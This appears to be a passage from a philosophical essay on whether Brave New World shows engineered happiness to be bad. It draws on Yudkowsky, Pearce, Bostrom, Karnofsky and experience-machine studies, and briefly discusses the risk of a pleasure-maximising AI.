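Yudkowsky's literary source in *Serious Stories* is Orwell's essay "Why Socialists Don't Believe in Fun", published in the magazine *Tribune* in December 1943. Orwell argued that people seem unable to describe happiness except as relief from effort or pain. Dickens can make a poor family look happy over a roast goose, while the inhabitants of perfect worlds "seem to have no spontaneous gaiety". Orwell saw this as a serious problem for socialists, who were asking people to work for a better world that nobody could make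 attractive.

*Eutopia is Scary* (2009) draws on the same essay. Yudkowsky thinks imaginary perfect worlds are dull because writers try to make them reassuring, and that a much better future would shock us, as the present would shock Benjamin Franklin. If he is right, a reader's horror at the World State is weak evidence that it is bad. He also warns against taking shock as a sign of progress, since most possible changes are for the worse.

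Neither *Serious Stories* nor *Eutopia is Scary* names *Brave New World*. The series seems to come closest to Huxley in another essay, from January 2009, which opens with a passage by Orwell that mentions the novel. Orwell says that books like Huxley's express modern man's real fear of "the rationalised hedonistic society which it is within his power to create". Yudkowsky uses the passage to explain why he is writing about fun, but does not discuss the novel.

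Most of the connection between Fun Theory and *Brave New World* comes from readers. One comment under that essay criticises the World State for being stable and not improving, and another criticises it for cutting people down to fit society's needs. LessWrong, where the series appeared, also lists a 2021 post, *Thoughts on Re-reading Brave New World*, under Fun Theory. It is therefore reasonable to use Fun Theory to criticise the World State, but misleading to call it Yudkowsky's reply to Huxley.

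### The Super Happy People

Yudkowsky's novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) contains a closer parallel. In it, a human spaceship meets two alien species. The Baby-Eaters eat most of their children, and the Super Happy People have abolished suffering among themselves and want to abolish it everywhere. They propose a compromise in which all three species would change, and humans would lose the capacity for pain. Like the Controllers, the Super Happy People would end suffering by altering the people who suffer.

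The Super Happy People are much more appealing than the Controllers, however. The fan wiki All The Tropes points out that they have friends, create new things, explore space and have better technology than humans. It argues that this undermines the story's case against wireheading, since the usual complaint is that people who stimulate their own pleasure stop doing everything else. The objection to an outside power remaking people remains, but it can't rely on stagnation or a caste system.

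The novella has two endings. In one, humanity accepts the change. In the other, crew members blow up a star and kill 15 billion people to stop the Super Happy People from reaching the rest of humanity. Yudkowsky said he had tried to present the aliens' case as favorably as possible, and some readers preferred the ending in which the aliens win. One of them could not see how a life without suffering was bad enough to justify killing so many people.

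## Does the novel show that engineered happiness would be bad?

People who find the World State horrible may be objecting to the harm it does, such as damaging embryos' brains and shocking infants on an electrified nursery floor, rather than to its citizens' happiness. Some readers did side with Yudkowsky's Super Happy People, who have friends, inventions and starships. The novel would be good evidence against engineered happiness only if its citizens were very happy and otherwise unharmed, and their lives still seemed bad.

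### How happy is the World State?

David Pearce, who wants to abolish suffering through biotechnology, thinks *Brave New World* has become a false symbol of universal happiness. He points out that Huxley's characters are often miserable. Bernard is bitter, Helmholtz is frustrated, and the Director of the Hatchery is publicly humiliated. Citizens take soma because unpleasant feelings keep coming back, and a society that had abolished suffering wouldn't need the drug. Pearce thinks the Controllers have flattened people's emotions, leaving less misery but also very little joy.

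The literary scholar John Farrell (2023), in *Aldous Huxley and the Rebels against Happiness*, reads the same society as one where conditioning has made people "almost universally content with their lot". Pearce and Farrell may both be right, since contentment falls well short of joy. Pearce's unhappy characters are nearly all Alphas, and a novelist needs discontented characters, so they are a poor guide to the lower castes, who make up most of the population. Huxley does show an Epsilon lift operator who goes into raptures on reaching the sunlit roof, then sinks back into his usual stupor on the way down.

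If Pearce is right, even a hedonist can criticise the World State, because it settles for mild contentment when its technology might have produced much greater happiness. But this only partly defends hedonism. Suppose the average Delta is happier than the average Londoner of 1932, who had to cope with disease, poverty and grief. Even if soma is a feeble drug, a hedonist would then have to prefer the World State to the London Huxley knew, and anyone who doesn't prefer it disagrees with hedonism.

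Instead of soma, Pearce proposes raising the level of mood that people return to after good or bad events. This level is partly inherited, and he would edit genes until people's worst moments felt better than the best moments do now. They would still have ups and downs, so they could still notice when something had gone wrong. In *Wirehead Hedonism versus paradise engineering*, Pearce argues that soma and the rat pressing its lever are misleading stereotypes of lifelong happiness. Drugs that raise levels of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, tend to make animals explore more and find more things rewarding. He therefore expects happier people to be more curious than Huxley's citizens, and he thinks they could be more intelligent and empathetic too.

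This is speculation, as Pearce admits, and existing drugs can't show what a redesigned brain would be like. But he only needs to show that happiness is possible without stagnation, and Huxley's plot supports him. Mond reads an ingenious new theory of biology and forbids its publication, so contentment has not been enough to end scientific curiosity in his society.

Pearce also finds a gap in Mond's argument about Cyprus. Mond says a society of Alphas fails because Alphas can't bear menial work. Pearce asks why people who can engineer moods couldn't make an Alpha enjoy such work, and adds that robots should be doing it anyway.

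### Crippled or enhanced?

The bioethicist Leon Kass has used the novel as a forecast. He told readers to read Huxley and then the newspapers. He predicted that people who gained technical control over human nature would inevitably end up pacified, drugged and mediocre, and that man would become "a contented cow" at his moment of triumph.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) agrees with Kass that Huxley's citizens lack dignity but denies that they are a warning about enhancement. They live no longer than we do, and the World State has stunted the minds of most of them. Bostrom calls the novel a tragedy about using technology "to deliberately cripple moral and intellectual capacities", which is the opposite of what he and other supporters of human enhancement propose. He finds no support for Kass's claim that such a society is inevitable.

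Bostrom and Pearce both think that Huxley's society misrepresents what they want. Pearce mainly complains that its citizens aren't happy enough, and Bostrom that they are less capable than they could have been. Mark Walker's *What is Living and What is Dead in Brave New World* (2013), a chapter in a book defending mood-enhancing pills, turns this kind of reply into a method. Walker argues that anyone using the novel as an objection to such pills first has to set aside extraneous elements such as indoctrination and stunting embryos with alcohol. This would leave very little of the plot, since Huxley never describes an intelligent, free and well-informed population that also takes a happiness pill.

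Bostrom would prevent a World State by letting individuals decide how to alter their own bodies and parents choose enhancements for their children. Charles McCormick, in *Universal Utopia. An Oxymoron?*, a reply to Pearce, objects that we should look at how people actually use such technologies. Genetic engineering goes to those who can pay for it, so a free market might produce castes without any Controllers. Pearce expects the cost to fall until almost everyone can afford it, as happened with mobile phones.

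Pearce's own forecast raises a more awkward problem. He expects people to stop ageing, and he says in *Wirehead Hedonism versus paradise engineering* that the Earth would then run out of room unless society regulated reproduction. He finds this unpleasant but sees no way around it. The state would decide who could be born, as it does in Huxley's London. Individual choice therefore can't be the only safeguard, though state control of births wouldn't by itself make Pearce's future as bad as the World State.

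Bostrom returned to perfected worlds in *Deep Utopia* (2024), a book about what people would live for if AI could do everything better than they could. In an interview about the book, Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), he lists *Brave New World* among the dystopias that most people can name, and says they would struggle to name a single utopia. He also thinks people dismiss pure pleasure too quickly and might change their minds if they tried it. He would add other things to pleasure, such as the appreciation of beauty and "artificial purpose", which means choosing a goal and agreeing not to take shortcuts, as a golfer does by using a club instead of carrying the ball to the hole.

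Citizens of the World State play golf too, so artificial purpose can't be the difference between Bostrom's utopia and Huxley's dystopia. The difference is that Bostrom would expand the players' minds. Whether this is enough is still disputed. Matthew Hammerton's (2024) review, also titled *Deep Utopia*, notes that Bostrom suggests intense pleasure and beauty might make up for a loss of meaning but never explains how to weigh one against the other. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia* says the remaining worry is that people would feel their lives were meaningful and be wrong, which is also John's worry about the man in the pneumatic chair.

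### Would any utopia sound this bad?

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, suggests in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* that readers' reaction to the World State may have more to do with the effect of describing a utopia in detail than with happiness. He thinks almost any detailed utopia sounds dull, homogeneous and alien. It sounds dull because it lacks the conflict and challenge that give people much of their satisfaction and help them form friendships. It sounds homogeneous because a writer can describe only a few ways of living, and readers imagine everyone being made to follow them. It sounds alien because people value many things about their present lives that they couldn't easily list, so they feel that something is missing.

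Karnofsky's example is *Walden Two*, a 1948 novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner about a community he meant to be attractive. Its members work about four hours a day, choose their jobs and spend the rest of their time on art, sport and study. Karnofsky thinks nearly every sentence of a summary of the book describes an improvement for most people, yet he pictured fake smiles and a vague pressure not to complain. By the time he reached the community's code of self-control and the counsellors who supervise how well members follow it, the community sounded to him almost exactly like *Brave New World*.

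Karnofsky concludes that turning a utopia into a dystopia is easier than it looks. Huxley amplifies all three problems, for example by having a student say that waiting nearly four weeks for a girl was horrible.

Karnofsky surveyed several hundred people to find out whether any utopia had broad appeal. He used descriptions from existing books and some he wrote himself, and none averaged as high as 4 out of 5. The highest-scoring world let people do whatever they liked as long as they didn't interfere with anyone else. This surprised him, because most respondents were on the political left, and a utopia he had written around government did very badly. The winning description also promised that everyone would be wealthy, fulfilled and surrounded by friends, so its score can't be attributed to freedom alone.

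Single improvements scored much higher. Karnofsky's *Visualizing Utopia* reports that "no one goes hungry", an end to violent conflict, and an end to discrimination by race or gender each scored at least 4.5. People seem to agree about particular changes but recoil from a complete world.

That result suggests testing the objections to the World State by adding each feature of the novel to the present separately. A world just like ours, except that technicians starve some embryos of oxygen so that they will grow up fit only for menial work, is neither dull nor alien, but it is still clearly worse than ours. The same goes for a world where babies are given electric shocks to stop them reading. Karnofsky's argument therefore does little to weaken the objection to castes and conditioning. It casts much more doubt on the feeling that a contented society must be creepy. On casual sex, for example,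 Karnofsky points out that sexual norms have moved some way towards Huxley's, but people who want to be monogamous generally face no pressure to stop, and he thinks the change has been good overall.

Huxley's tastes probably add to the effect. Farrell shows from essays of the same period that Huxley thought eugenics and rule by an elite might be needed to save civilisation. His real disgust was for mass entertainment, especially in Los Angeles, which he called "the City of Dreadful Joy". He also argued that some experiences are precious only because few people can have them. A reader who shudders at the feelies may partly be sharing Huxley's contempt for popular films.

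But not everything in the novel counts against the World State. Farrell notes that Huxley made John more neurotic as he revised the manuscript, and describes John's debate with Mond as a standoff. If Huxley had wanted only to make readers hate Mond, he would have given him a saner opponent.

### Readers who accept the World State

Some readers approve of the society in the novel. In *Thoughts on Re-reading Brave New World*, a LessWrong user called chemslug recalls an economist who insisted that the book describes a utopia. She argued that the society has succeeded because everyone is happy in the place they were conditioned to occupy, and that it sends its few misfits to islands instead of killing them.

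Her view follows from hedonism if the citizens are happy enough, and also from preference satisfaction, the view that a life goes well to the extent that people get what they want. chemslug replied that the citizens might report being happy but weren't flourishing "under any reasonable definition". Their world had no families, romances or art and almost nothing to strive for, and it sounded to chemslug like purgatory at best. This reply doesn't settle the disagreement, because the economist could ask what flourishing adds to the life of someone who never misses it, which is more or less what Mond asks John.

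Another commenter wouldn't call the World State a utopia but couldn't easily call it a dystopia either. Most people in it are happy, though nobody is trying to make them happier still, and the islands might leave some room for scientific progress. chemslug replied by separating how people experience a society from what the society can accomplish, and said Huxley's world was clearly bad because it stunted what people could accomplish. This objection is clearer than the one about flourishing and close to Bostrom's, but it would not apply to a contented society that kept making discoveries.

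A third commenter called the book the worst they had read in five years. They thought the economy, the science and the characters' behaviour made no sense, and that Huxley had exaggerated trends he disliked, such as weaker families and less guilt about sex, to make them look bad. If the commenter is right, Kass can't use the novel as a forecast, because a society that could never exist isn't evidence of where technology is leading. The novel could still help people decide what they value, since thought experiments don't have to be plausible.

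### The experience machine

The best-known thought experiment about engineered happiness comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick and involves none of the novel's castes, Controllers or conditioning. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted. You would float in a tank with electrodes in your brain, believing you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years you would come out briefly to choose your next set of experiences. Nozick thought people would refuse to plug in because they want to be a certain kind of person, to be in contact with reality, and to do things rather than just feel as if they were doing them.

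Nozick argued that if experience were all that mattered, nobody would have a reason to refuse to enter the experience machine. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, about 77% of philosophers said that they, like Nozick, wouldn't enter it, and about 13% said they would.

Luke Muehlhauser, who later ran the AI research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, applied the idea to AI in *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* (2011). He was answering people who thought programming a superintelligent machine to maximise pleasure would make it safe. In his version, scientists connect you to a machine that gives you overwhelming pleasure for an unusually long life, then launch you into deep space at close to the speed of light so that nobody can interfere. Most people he asked said they would refuse, because they also wanted to travel or to help the people they loved.

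Muehlhauser knew that people can misjudge their own desires, so he added a second step from neuroscience. Wanting something and liking it depend on different, though overlapping, brain systems. Researchers can measure liking in rats by how they lick their lips at a sweet taste. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine still lick their lips when someone puts sugar in their mouths, but they will starve beside food rather than get it, so they like the sugar without wanting it. The two systems usually work together, which is why people easily assume that pleasure is all they want.

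Pearce's *Wirehead Hedonism versus paradise engineering* describes a comparison that roughly fits this account. Animals with unlimited heroin, which acts on the opioid system associated with liking, still eat and sleep. Animals with unlimited cocaine, which raises dopamine, do little but take it and die within a month. This casts doubt on Pearce's claim that electrical stimulation gives a pleasure that never fades. A rat that keeps pressing a lever wants to press it, but may not be enjoying itself much. An AI that judged people's pleasure by how eagerly they came back for more could also mistake wanting for liking.

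The neuroscience shows only that people are not motivated by pleasure alone, a narrower conclusion than Muehlhauser's opponents might fear. A hedonist can accept this and still say that people who want other things are wrong about what is good for them, as an addict is. But the finding is a reason not to let a pleasure-maximising AI decide the question, because it would override what most people want on the basis of a disputed theory.

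### Asking people who are already inside

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard suspected that people refuse Nozick's machine partly because of status quo bias, the tendency to prefer the life they have because it is the one they have. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), he reversed the choice by asking people to imagine that they were already in an experience machine. A stranger comes to the door and explains that their brains were plugged in by mistake. They can go back to their real lives, or stay and forget the conversation. De Brigard told different groups different things about the life outside.

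| What people heard about their real life | Would stay in the machine | Would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 54% |
| They are prisoners in a maximum-security prison | 87% | 13% |
| They are multimillionaire artists in Monaco | 50% | 50% |

Only 13% chose the prison, far fewer than would be expected if people cared above all about living in reality. Half preferred to keep the life they knew rather than leave for Monaco, where life promised to be both real and luxurious. Most should have left if they cared only about pleasure. De Brigard concluded that status quo bias explains much of the usual reaction to Nozick's machine.

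Later experiments support part of this. Dan Weijers (2014) gave people a version of Nozick's original choice, and 84% refused to connect, though some gave reasons the story had ruled out, such as fear that the machine would break down. He then asked about a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, so that neither was the status quo. A small majority thought the machine would be the better choice for him. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) found that 29% would plug into a machine but 53% would take a pill with similar effects, so some of the resistance seems to be to the machinery. Nearly nine in ten would take a pill that helped them function better in the real world.

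However, status quo bias can't explain why 54% of De Brigard's first group chose to leave, since leaving meant giving up a familiar life for one they knew nothing about. Some may have been curious or hoped for something better, but many probably wanted a real life for its own sake. The popularity of the last pill also suggests this, since it changes people without cutting them off from the world. That pill is also much closer than soma to what Pearce and Bostrom propose.

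These experiments bear more directly on soma than on conditioning. Lenina's friends and games are real, so a preference for reality gives her no reason to leave London. Pearce offers a reversal that fits her case better. He imagines a civilisation that has abolished ageing, disease and suffering, and asks what we could say to persuade its members to bring them back. They would think we were mad. So readers who would refuse to join the World State might also refuse to leave it if they had grown up there.

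The reversal works less well for the castes. An Epsilon would also refuse to change places with an Alpha, but the World State has damaged the abilities he would need to compare the two lives. His refusal is therefore poor evidence that the damage did not harm him.

Karnofsky imagines a fairer way to choose between utopias. People start in a waiting room with doors to several of them, including a world of constant pleasure, and can arrange to find themselves back in the room after ten years to decide whether to return. This would reduce status quo bias, because they would have lived in more than one world before deciding. But it works only if they come back able to judge what they have seen. Anyone conditioned for those ten years to love the World State would choose to return to it.
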